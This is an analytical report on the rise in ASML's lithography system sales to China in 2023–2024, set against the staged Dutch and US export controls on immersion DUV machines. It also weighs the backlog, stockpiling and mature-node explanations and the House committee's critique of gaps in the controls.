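# ASML's China sales surge of 2023–2024 and the Dutch and US export restrictions

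## Which machines were restricted, by whom, and from when?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography systems, which project circuit patterns onto the silicon wafers from which chips are cut. It sold 449 systems in 2023 and 418 in 2024 (ASML, 2025). In those two years Chinese chipmakers bought far more from ASML than before, and their share of its system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49% in the first half of 2024. Meanwhile, the Dutch and US governments were tightening the rules on what ASML could ship to them. They did so in stages, so what a Chinese factory could get depended on the date, the model and sometimes the factory's location.

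### EUV, immersion DUV and dry DUV

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes, print the finest patterns, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses wavelengths of 193 nm and up. Dry DUV machines have air between the last lens and the wafer, while immersion DUV machines have a film of water there, which lets the lens focus the light more sharply and print finer patterns.

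How much finer follows from a formula that the Dutch government wrote into its export rules:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine using 193 nm light cannot resolve features smaller than about 48 nm. ASML's NXT:2000i, an immersion machine, has a numerical aperture of 1.35 and can resolve features of about 36 nm. The Dutch threshold of 45 nm therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

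"7 nm" is a trade name for a chip generation rather than a measurement, but the generation's densest layers are still too fine for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. Manufacturers instead split a layer's pattern over several masks (the stencils that carry it) and expose the wafer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so the factory produces fewer wafers. It also adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work). SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, still used ASML immersion machines to make the 7 nm processors in Huawei's 2023 smartphone, according to Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024).

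Repeated exposure is also why the Dutch rules set a limit for overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. ASML's newer immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, have an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less. The older NXT:1970i and 1980i have an error between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. Evertiq, an electronics trade site, describes these older models as suited to 7 nm-class production, but many of ASML's customers use such machines for mature nodes, the older chip generations that go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

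### Sales measures and types of control

ASML publishes two sales totals, and China's share differs between them. Net system sales cover only machines, while total net sales also include servicing and upgrades. *Financial performance*, a section of ASML's 2025 annual report, breaks the 2024 total of €28.3 billion into €21.8 billion of system sales and €6.5 billion of service and upgrade sales. The quarterly regional figures, including the 8% and 49% above, are shares of net system sales. ASML's annual figures for China, 36.1% in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025, are shares of total net sales.

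A country-wide export control requires a licence to sell a given machine to any buyer in China. An entity-based control applies only to named companies or particular factories, so other factories in China may be able to buy the same machine freely. The Dutch controls are country-wide, and in law they apply to every destination outside the EU; the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the policy as "country-neutral". The US controls on ASML's immersion machines have targeted particular buyers.

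As the exporter, ASML applies for the licence. The application goes to the head of Dutch Customs and names the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The foreign trade minister decides and may attach conditions. A company can file a trial application on the same form, available from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. The decision is national but made within a common EU legal framework, as the government told the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

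### The rules in order

| Date | Measure | Machines | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Dutch restriction | EUV | China |
| October 2022 | US rules | US-origin equipment; support by US persons | Advanced Chinese fabs (chip factories) |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch order, announced 8 March, published 30 June | NXT:2000i and later | All outside the EU |
| 1 September to 31 December 2023 | Dutch licences | NXT:2000i and later | ASML's Chinese customers |
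| 17 October 2023 | US rule, effective after 30 days | NXT:1970i and 1980i | A limited number of advanced Chinese fabs |
| Disclosed 1 January 2024 | Partial revocation of a Dutch licence | NXT:2050i and 2100i | A few Chinese customers |
| 7 September 2024 | Dutch order | NXT:1970i and 1980i | All outside the EU |
| 2 December 2024 | US rules | No models named by ASML | Chiefly listed Chinese companies |
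| 1 April 2025 | Dutch order | Measuring and inspection tools, speed upgrades, some software | All outside the EU |
| 15 November 2025 | EU list and Dutch order | NXT:2000i and later move to the EU list | No change |

The US rules of October 2022 came before the Dutch ones, as EPP Europe News noted in *Netherlands to restrict semiconductor exports to China* (2023). The US rules required licences for US equipment bound for advanced Chinese fabs and limited what US persons could do to support those fabs, even with equipment from elsewhere. ASML could still ship immersion machines from the Netherlands to China.

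The Dutch announcement followed on 8 March 2023, in a letter to parliament from Liesje Schreinemacher, then foreign trade minister (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as military ones, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials would weigh each licence application against these aims. Schreinemacher preferred an international control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common export lists, but the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so she chose a national list.

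The letter referred only to the "most advanced" immersion DUV machines, without naming models. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML interpreted this as the NXT:2000i and later, but said it had no exact definition. The government deliberately excluded older machines. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2023, it said it wanted to avoid needlessly disrupting the supply of common technology, but would consider further measures if exports of such technology turned out to harm security.

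The order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It forbids exporting listed equipment without a licence from the minister. The list includes lithography machines that meet both the 45 nm and the 1.50 nm limits, along with their specially designed parts, software and technology. It also includes some deposition equipment, which lays thin films of material on a wafer. Schreinemacher explained in her note to the order that the resulting chips can contribute to advanced weapons, so the government needs to check the end user and the end use beforehand. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that. On 30 June, ASML confirmed in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that the order covered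 the NXT:2000i and later systems, and that its other systems, except EUV, remained outside Dutch control.

The order has no transitional clause, so a contract signed before 1 September gave ASML no right to deliver after that date. Deliveries continued only because the government granted licences. In a statement quoted in TMTPost's *ASML* (2023), the company said that it could meet its signed contracts and ship the restricted models to China until the end of 2023. From 1 January 2024 it expected to receive essentially no licences for Chinese customers. The end-of-year date therefore came from the licences and ASML's expectation of Dutch policy, not from the order. News reports that the Dutch restrictions took "full effect" in January 2024 were describing the practical result, since the licence requirement had already applied for four months.

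On 17 October 2023 the US published a rule restricting some of ASML's older machines. In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML said it understood the rule to apply to a limited number of advanced fabs in China. After talks with US officials, ASML specified in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule restricted "certain mid critical DUV immersion lithography systems" at those sites, which in ASML's range meant the 1970i and 1980i. The US could restrict machines built in Veldhoven because ASML uses American suppliers, as Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* explained. Chinese factories making only mature-node chips fell outside this rule and could continue to order the 1980i.

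In its statement of 1 January 2024, ASML also disclosed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for shipping the 2050i and 2100i in 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China. ASML gave no reason. The 2023 order lets the minister withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied wrong information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of national foreign and security policy. Nobody accused ASML of a breach, so the reason was probably policy.

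Bloomberg reported that the push had come from Washington. According to its unnamed sources, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the Dutch government about the shipments late in 2023. Dutch officials asked the Americans to contact ASML directly, and US officials then asked the company to halt scheduled deliveries immediately. The White House and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment. ASML confirmed the revocation, but the only talks with the US government it mentioned were about the scope of the American rules. Bloomberg's anonymous sources are therefore the only evidence for the American request. Their account is probably right, because it is detailed, it fits the timing, and neither government denied it. It does not establish how many machines were involved or how ASML's cancellations related to the Dutch revocation.

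For most of 2024, ASML needed an American licence, but not a Dutch one, to sell a 1970i or 1980i to an advanced Chinese fab. Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, changed that with the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), an order published on 6 September and in force the next day. It extended the Dutch licence requirement to machines with an overlay of between 1.50 and 2.40 nm and left earlier licences valid. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said the company would now apply to the Dutch rather than the US government. It cited a clause in the US export regulations under which US control of such machines lapses once the exporting country controls them itself. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) presented the step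 as a practical one that should ease tension between the two governments. China's commerce ministry objected that Washington was coercing other countries into tighter controls.

ASML called this a "technical change", which may be fair commercially, but the legal restriction became broader. The American rule had covered a limited number of fabs, so Techzine overstates its reach in saying that the US had already blocked these machines for Chinese customers. The Dutch order covers every buyer outside the EU, so a mature-node factory in China that needed no Dutch licence for a 1980i in August needed one in September. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government said it would assess applications case by case and that this was "not an export ban".

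The US rules of 2 December 2024 again mainly targeted particular buyers, by adding them to the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. ASML (2024) said that the rules took effect immediately, except for some parts delayed to 31 December, but the company did not name any models or customers. In its next annual report, it warned that the list of restricted entities could grow and that it had no control over the licensing process.

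Later Dutch changes mostly covered equipment and software used with the machines. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), published on 15 January and in force from 1 April 2025, extended the controls to tools that measure and inspect wafers, software that optimises patterns for DUV masks, and equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by 1% or more. Without this last control, a customer could improve a machine it already owns. According to Reuters, the trade ministry said the changes covered a "very limited" number of technologies, and ASML expected no additional effect on its business.

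The European Commission had added the class of machines that includes the NXT:2000i and later models to the EU's common control list, so the *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (Staatscourant, 2025), published on 24 November 2025, removed it from the Dutch list with effect from 15 November. Customs converted the existing licences. The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch list. The MATCH Act, a much broader American measure, was still a bill in late November 2026, and the Dutch trade minister opposed it (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

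### How much notice buyers had

The dates for the NXT:2000i and later machines matter most for the surge. Chinese buyers learned on 8 March 2023 that a licence requirement was coming, and ASML's licences let it deliver until 31 December. That gave them 298 days: 177 before the order took effect and 121 under licence. For the few customers affected by the partial revocation, deliveries had to stop some weeks sooner. Buyers of the 1970i and 1980i had a day's warning of the Dutch requirement in 2024. Klever's ministry said it chose that start date to spare the industry significant harm. Schreinemacher had similarly defended the longer lead time of 2023, saying it gave companies the time they needed to adapt. Critics later objected that the lead time gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy.

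## How large was the surge, and was it stockpiling?

ASML's system sales to China were roughly €2.3 billion in 2022, €6.4 billion in 2023 and €8.9 billion in 2024. Sales were highest in 2024, after the licences for the NXT:2000i and later machines had expired. A rush to beat that deadline may have contributed to the surge, but it cannot fully explain it.

### Sales by quarter

ASML publishes China's share of net system sales each quarter but not the amount in euros. The amounts below are that share multiplied by the quarter's net system sales. ASML rounds the shares to whole percentages, so each amount could be off by up to about €35 million.

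| Quarter | Net system sales (€bn) | China's share | China (€bn) | All other regions (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 5.34 | 8% | 0.43 | 4.91 |
| Q2 2023 | 5.61 | 24% | 1.35 | 4.26 |
| Q3 2023 | 5.31 | 46% | 2.44 | 2.87 |
| Q4 2023 | 5.68 | 39% | 2.22 | 3.47 |
| Q1 2024 | 3.97 | 49% | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.76 | 49% | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Q3 2024 | 5.93 | 47% | 2.79 | 3.14 |
| Q4 2024 | 7.12 | 27% | 1.92 | 5.19 |

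Taipei Times (2023) reported the shares for the first three quarters of 2023, and Counterpoint Research reported the share for the fourth. The South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up* reported the 49% for early 2024, and NBC Boston reported the same share for the next quarter. The last two shares come from ASML's year-end presentation (2025).

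China's share peaked in the first half of 2024, but its spending peaked in the third quarter of that year, at €2.8 billion. The share was highest when other customers were buying least. Their purchases fell from €4.9 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to €2.0 billion a year later. China spent half a billion euros less in the first quarter of 2024 than in the third quarter of 2023, but its share was three percentage points higher.

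The drop to 27% at the end of 2024 is misleading in the same way. Chinese purchases fell by about €0.9 billion, but even if they had held steady, China's share would have dropped to 35%, because customers elsewhere bought €2.1 billion more than in the previous quarter.

The 8% of early 2023 is also a poor baseline. China's share for all of 2022 was 15%, according to Counterpoint Research, so the surge started from an unusually weak quarter. From that 15%, the share roughly doubled in 2023 and had nearly tripled by 2024.

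China accounted for 29% of ASML's €21.9 billion in system sales in 2023, or €6.4 billion, and 41% of €21.8 billion in 2024, or €8.9 billion, a rise of 40%. Taiwan's share was slightly larger than China's in 2023, at 30% (TechNode, *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year*, 2024).

Some accounts give a figure of 36% for 2024, which is China's share of total net sales. This is lower than its share of system sales because China bought only about €1.3 billion of servicing and upgrades, a fifth of ASML's sales in that category. China's share of total net sales in 2023 was 26.3%, according to ASML's annual report as quoted by TechPowerUp.

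### Which machines China bought

The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, obtained sales data from ASML and four other chip equipment makers for a 2025 report. The report gives China's share of the machines ASML sold. Multiplying the overall share by ASML's worldwide totals gives the approximate number of machines sold to China.

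| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of immersion systems | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| China's share of dry systems | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| China's share of all lithography systems | 29% | 44% | 59% |
| Lithography systems sold to China | 100 | 198 | 247 |
| Lithography systems sold elsewhere | 245 | 251 | 171 |

In 2023 ASML sold 104 more systems than in 2022, and China accounted for almost the entire increase. In 2024 ASML sold fewer systems overall, as sales to China rose by about 50 systems while sales elsewhere fell by 80.

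The committee contrasts China's 59% share of machines with its 36% share of revenue. The 36% includes servicing, so China's 41% share of system sales is a fairer comparison. Most of the remaining gap comes from EUV machines, which are far more expensive and which China cannot buy.

Most of the growth in ASML's China system sales in 2024 came from immersion machines. China bought about 56 of the 125 that ASML sold in 2023, and about 90 of the 129 it sold in 2024. The average price in 2024 was about €74 million, so 34 more machines would cost €2.5 billion, as much as the whole increase in China's system purchases that year. China probably spent somewhat less than that on the extra machines, because it was buying older models.

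Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the committee, while those for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. If "orders" means deliveries, and nearly all of the 90 immersion machines in 2024 were 1980i's, then a little over 30 of the 56 in 2023 were too. That leaves about 25 of the newer models restricted by the Dutch rules of 2023. At that year's average immersion price of €72 million, they would have cost €1.8 billion, or more than a quarter of China's system purchases. The share could be nearer a third, since newer models probably cost more than the average. Even so, most of the money in 2023 went on machines the Dutch rules did not cover.

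### Three possible causes

Chinese purchases could have risen because ASML was clearing a backlog, because chipmakers were buying ahead of restrictions, or because they were building mature-node fabs. These causes can operate together, but each would have different observable effects.

| Cause | When customers ordered | What they bought | Sales afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Mostly in 2021 and 2022 | Whatever they had wanted then | Fall once ASML has caught up |
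| Buying ahead of restrictions | After signs of new rules | Models they expected to lose | Fall, because customers already have the machines |
| Mature-node expansion | Over several years, as fabs went up | Dry and older immersion machines together | Hold up while construction continues |

### The backlog

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors in October 2023 that most of that year's shipments to China filled orders placed in 2022 (Insider Monkey, *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). He said the fill rate for Chinese customers had been "significantly less than 50%" over the previous two years because worldwide demand exceeded what ASML could produce. ASML could fill the Chinese orders, he explained, once customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said in an interview transcribed by Alpha Spread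 that some of the orders dated from 2021.

ASML gave this account before China's share jumped. In April 2023, when the share was 8%, ASML's *Q1 2023 financial results* described major customers delaying machines and others taking them, particularly DUV systems for mature nodes. Some of the five toolmakers also told the House committee that they had made up for weak demand elsewhere by shipping backlogged orders to China.

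The unit and quarterly sales figures also fit this explanation. China received about 100 systems in 2022. If that was half of what it had ordered, its orders totaled about 200, almost exactly the number it received in 2023. Between the first and third quarters of 2023, ASML's system sales barely changed, but China's purchases rose by €2.0 billion and purchases elsewhere fell by about as much.

The order book provides stronger evidence. In the third quarter of 2023, ASML took €2.1 billion of non-EUV orders from all countries combined, but delivered €2.4 billion of systems to China alone. Since China cannot order EUV machines, ASML must have been filling Chinese orders faster than new ones arrived.

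The explanation fits 2024 less well. Wennink did not expect the 2023 volume to recur, yet sales to China grew by 40%. heise online's *Lithography systems* concluded from his and Dassen's remarks in April 2024 that the sales no longer came only from the previous year's bookings.

A rough calculation supports that reading. From January 2023 to September 2024, ASML delivered about €13.5 billion of systems to China. In October 2024 Dassen said that China made up around 20% of the backlog, according to ASML's interview transcript. The backlog was just over €36 billion, so about €7 billion of Chinese orders were outstanding. If Chinese customers had placed all the delivered and outstanding orders before 2023, those orders would have made up more than half of ASML's €38.9 billion backlog in early 2023. That is hard to believe, because the backlog also contained other countries' orders and all the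 EUV machines, so Chinese chipmakers must have kept ordering in quantity.

### What buyers could have known in 2022

ASML shipped so many machines to China in 2023 because it was filling a backlog of orders, but the backlog doesn't show why Chinese chipmakers had ordered them. They could have placed the 2022 orders as a precaution against export controls.

Chinese buyers had reasons to worry by then. They had been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. The US had put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, with a presumption against licences for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nm and below. In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that US officials were pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling DUV machines to China, and the US rules followed in October.

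But nobody had announced a DUV limit. ASML (2022) said on 19 October that, on its initial assessment, the American restrictions did not change the rules for lithography equipment shipped from the Netherlands, and that it expected little direct effect on its 2023 shipments. A Chinese buyer in late 2022 could reasonably fear a restriction but could not know which models it would cover or when it would start, and buyers who ordered in 2021 had even less information.

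ASML does not break its bookings down by country, so it is unclear how many Chinese orders came after the July report. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2023) lists total bookings of €8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2022, €8.9 billion in the third, €6.3 billion in the fourth and €3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023. Bookings were already very high before July, and they fell after the October rules. These totals could hide a rush of Chinese orders if customers elsewhere cut theirs by more.

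Some of the 2022 demand may also have been inflated. Customers have a reason to ask for more than they need when a supplier delivers less than half of what they ask for. But Wennink said the Chinese customers had prepaid, which makes over-ordering expensive.

Taipei Times wrote in October 2023 that Chinese chipmakers had "boosted orders ahead of looming export controls", and TrendForce, a market research firm, said they had rushed to place substantial orders. The order figures for 2023 are evidence against both claims. Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES, claimed only that ASML had sped up its shipments to China, which is plausible because ASML had to ship the newer machines before its licences ran out.

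### The 1980i in 2024

The case that Chinese fabs bought ahead of new controls is stronger for 2024. From January, the 1980i was the most capable immersion machine that most of them could still get, and the US had already restricted it at the most advanced fabs, so it was the obvious candidate for the next control.

China's purchases shifted towards immersion systems, which made up 34 of the roughly 50 additional machines it bought in 2024. The other 16 or so were dry machines, which the Dutch and US controls on ASML's models did not cover. Some customers bought the 1980i because they could no longer buy a 2050i or 2100i. On the estimate above, this substitution would account for about 25 of the nearly 60 extra 1980i's, and the rest were additional purchases.

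The timing also suggests stockpiling. China's spending peaked in the quarter when the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the 1980i, and fell by a third in the next quarter. But buyers had only a day's notice of that order, so they would have been acting on a general expectation of tighter controls. The new licence procedure may also explain the fall.

### Mature-node fabs

ASML also argued that China was expanding its mature-node capacity. Dassen said in April 2024 that China was strong "because it's adding capabilities that we think the world needs". Heise online, which reported the remark, wrote that Chinese companies were particularly interested in systems for mature nodes, including those for controllers and sensors of 90 nm and coarser.

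The dry machines are good evidence that Chinese buyers were fitting out fabs, not only stockpiling. China bought about 141 of them in 2023 and 157 in 2024, or around two-thirds of all the lithography systems it received. Buyers had no need to rush orders for dry machines to beat a restriction on immersion machines, but a fab needs both because immersion machines print the finest layers and cheaper dry machines can print the rest.

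China had many fabs to equip. TechPowerUp, relaying TMTPost's interview with Shen Bo, ASML's China president, reported that about 1,400 of the company's DUV and measuring machines were installed in China and that the country planned 25 new fabs for 12-inch wafers over five years. The 247 lithography systems of 2024 would equal more than a sixth of the installed total, a large addition for one year but a believable one given how much China was building.

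The House committee, which wants much tighter controls, also provides evidence for the mature-node explanation. It found that China was gaining market share in older chips, while its capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little. This suggests that much of the equipment is being used in mature-node fabs. The committee objects that these fabs can also use the 1980i to make 7 nm chips, though at reduced efficiency and yield, so a customer that makes mature chips today could make advanced ones later.

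Mature-node expansion also partly overlaps with buying ahead of restrictions. State-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, the committee found, and China's main state chip fund had recently raised at least another $48 billion. China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2015, well before the broad controls on equipment, but the controls gave it another reason to build quickly. A state-owned fab may have a real use for its machines and still have bought them early because it feared losing access.

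### Idle machines and early purchases

People use "stockpiling" to mean both hoarding unused machines and bringing forward purchases that customers would have made anyway. The evidence for the two is very different.

Dassen later denied that Chinese customers were stockpiling, saying that they install ASML's machines in their fabs. ASML is well placed to know, because fabs depend on it for maintenance. But it also has a commercial interest in denying stockpiling, since evidence of it would strengthen the case for tighter controls and suggest that future sales would be weak.

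The House committee refers to "vast stockpiles of sophisticated" equipment. Its leaders had already accused China of stockpiling in their first letters to the toolmakers, before they had the companies' data. The report's evidence for stockpiling is sales figures, which don't show whether machines are in use or in storage. A count of machines in storage, or figures on how heavily Chinese fabs use them, would be much better evidence, but ASML's results include neither.

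Large-scale hoarding therefore looks unlikely. It would mean leaving machines unused that cost tens of millions of euros each, and it fits poorly with the many dry machines and with China's growing output of older chips. But Dassen's denial does not rule out early purchases, because a chipmaker can install a machine in 2024 that it would otherwise have bought in 2026. The 1980i figures suggest that some chipmakers did this. Only later sales can show how many, since customers who bought early would then need fewer machines.

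## Did the surge reveal gaps in the export controls?

The surge did reveal gaps, but most lay in what the rules covered, not in how governments enforced them. Critics make four separate complaints:

- Timing: long notice and licensed shipments let buyers take delivery before the limits applied.
- Scope: most Chinese fabs could still buy the 1980i, which can make 7 nm chips.
- Alignment: the Dutch rules did not follow the US lists of restricted companies.
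- Enforcement: machines sold for mature nodes could end up making advanced chips, and ASML kept servicing machines in China.

### The House committee's evidence

Much of the evidence comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 7 October 2025. The committee spent 11 months investigating ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the US companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which together make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. It obtained their sales data for the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the data were accurate and kept most of its documents private, so outsiders cannot check its totals. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

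The committee counts a Chinese company as a restricted entity if it or a known parent or affiliate is on one of three US lists: the Commerce Department's Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and a Defense Department list of companies with military links. Only the Entity List requires export licences.

In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of products to companies that were already restricted entities at the time of sale. That is about €2.6 billion at the committee's exchange rate, or roughly a quarter of ASML's revenue from China that year, and the rest came from companies that were not on any of the lists. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to restricted entities, and the three US companies together sold $786 million.

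The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not allege that any of the five companies broke US, Dutch or Japanese law, so the $2.98 billion is a measure of what the rules allowed. All five companies told the committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

### Timing

The committee's leaders warned the Dutch and Japanese governments in October 2024 that controls would lose their effect if updating them took a year or more. The Dutch had twice taken almost that long to follow US rules. Their first order took effect about 11 months after the US rules of October 2022, and their order on the 1970i and 1980i came almost 11 months after the US rule on those machines.

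By the earlier estimate, the delay let China receive perhaps 25 machines of the NXT:2000i generation or later in 2023, though some of them probably arrived before the government could have stopped them. Most of ASML's shipments that year filled older orders, so the notice period mainly gave buyers time to receive machines they had already ordered.

The Dutch government could have stopped deliveries on 1 September 2023, but it chose to license them. The argument for licensing is that ASML and its customers had signed their contracts before the rule existed, and that companies needed time to adapt. As a result, China received more of the best immersion machines it could get. According to the committee, these machines can work on chips of the 5 nm generation and sometimes 3 nm, though probably at reduced yields. ASML told the committee that this would also require advanced deposition and etching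 equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense.

The government gave only a day's notice of its 2024 order on the 1980i, so it could move quickly when it wanted to. By then, however, Chinese fabs had probably received most of the 1980i machines they would get that year.

### Scope

The 1980i gap was bigger than the one left by the notice period, because it involved more machines and was deliberate. Until September 2024, ASML needed no licence to sell a 1980i to a Chinese fab that made only mature-node chips. The committee argues that China "could be diverting them to advanced production" and that a country-wide restriction is the most direct way to prevent this.

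The Dutch government had left older machines out of its export controls to avoid disrupting the supply of common technology. The US government similarly limited its country-wide controls to tools needed only for advanced chips, to protect the production of older chips. The 1980i is useful for both advanced and older chips, including those at 28 nm, so a ban would also affect ordinary fabs.

The committee accepts that consequence. It also wants to hold back China's production of many older chips, because weapons use them and because China is gaining market share. Whether the 1980i was a serious gap therefore depends partly on the goal. The gap was enormous if the goal was to limit the whole Chinese chip industry. If the goal was only to limit advanced chips, the existing rules look better, because the committee itself found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had expanded little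 since 2020 and that Chinese companies had a low single-digit share of the world market.

That finding is good evidence that Chinese fabs had not moved most of their new immersion machines to 7 nm production. But the committee published it only about a year after Chinese purchases peaked, and a new fab takes time to reach full output, so some of the machines could still add to advanced capacity later.

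The committee's summary describes the DUV machines that China was buying as banned only for specific Chinese companies. For the 1980i, this was about a year out of date, because the Dutch order of September 2024 had introduced a licence requirement. ASML expected this requirement not to affect its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*, so it presumably expected to get licences. The Dutch government can now stop these sales, and the remaining gap is in its licensing policy.

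ASML's main objection to a wider ban is that it would help Chinese competitors. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that further restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst whom Zhang interviewed, said restrictions had limited the flow of some advanced equipment in the short term but had not stopped Chinese companies from progressing in mature nodes and replacing foreign tools.

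The committee replies that China is already trying as hard as it can. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap aimed to produce immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Ten years later, China had no commercially viable machine of either kind, although Yuliangsheng, a Chinese company, had reportedly built a DUV prototype that SMIC was testing. The committee adds that more money might not help much, because Chinese toolmakers may be unable to use it effectively.

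This is a good answer to the claim that a ban would make China try harder, but a ban would also give Chinese toolmakers customers. The committee argues that toolmakers need large sales and constant feedback from fabs to improve. If ASML could not sell to Chinese fabs, those fabs would have to buy Chinese lithography machines, even poor ones. The committee expects a broad ban to reduce the number of fabs, leaving Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers overall. That might happen if the ban covered every important type of tool, but it is less likely if the ban covered only lithography.

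### Alignment

ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to already restricted companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the three US companies' sales to them fell by 56%. (An endnote in the committee's report gives a 16% increase for the US companies, but the revenue shares in the main text are consistent with the fall.) In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that other countries must not undermine US controls by "backfilling", or selling what US companies cannot (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*).

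The Dutch answer that their rules depend on the machine, not on a foreign government's list of companies, and that each country should decide its own export controls. This is legally correct. The committee acknowledges that ASML needs no US licence for most of its exports, even to companies on the Entity List. But the US did influence Dutch policy. *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, an analysis from IEP Bocconi, a policy institute in Milan, attributes the 2023 restrictions to US pressure that the Dutch government, with little support from the rest of the EU, could not withstand.

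American politicians also complain that the difference is unfair to US companies. A supporter quoted in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Congressman Baumgartner, said it "puts American companies last". The complaint is reasonable for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with US toolmakers, but it hardly applies to ASML, which, as the committee concedes, has no US competitor in lithography.

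Following the US lists would have blocked some of ASML's sales, but fewer than the $2.98 billion suggests. The committee also counted sales to companies that were on the lists by February 2025, whether or not they had been restricted when they bought the equipment:

| Share of worldwide revenue, 2024 | From companies already restricted at the time of sale | From companies restricted by February 2025 |
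|---|---|---|
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |
| KLA and Lam Research | 2% | 20% |

By the second count, the US companies relied on these customers as much as their foreign competitors did. Much of the difference between the two counts comes from companies that the US government listed only in December 2024. Two of these, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and the committee considers them part of a network of fabs working for Huawei.

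Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer Chinese companies were standing in for the listed ones. If so, and if the Netherlands had adopted the US lists, part of ASML's business would have moved to unlisted buyers instead of ending.

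Listing a company does not always stop sales to it, either. Between 2021 and 2024 the US approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates, and refused 22. The approved equipment was very likely not for advanced chips, but the US was still allowing the kind of sale to a listed company that the committee criticises ASML for making.

ASML and Tokyo Electron may have become more cautious after the December 2024 listings. Their sales to restricted entities in early 2025 were below the 2024 level but still above the 2022 level.

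### Enforcement and servicing

A mature-node fab could help produce advanced chips by sending a machine to another factory or by running a 7 nm process on it itself. The committee warns of both but documents no case of a fab doing either with an ASML machine.

The committee's best evidence is about the close ties between some buyers. For example, the memory chipmaker CXMT is a restricted entity, but its sister company CXJD is not, and CXJD buys from all five toolmakers. The committee says the two companies support each other's work, so a supplier can sell to CXJD legally and still have little control over who benefits.

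ASML keeps full-time staff at Chinese fabs to maintain and calibrate its machines, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Those staff would probably notice if a machine disappeared. But they may find it harder to tell which chips a machine is making, and ASML has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. The committee recommends that suppliers sell only to final users, inspect the fabs regularly and, where appropriate, install location trackers.

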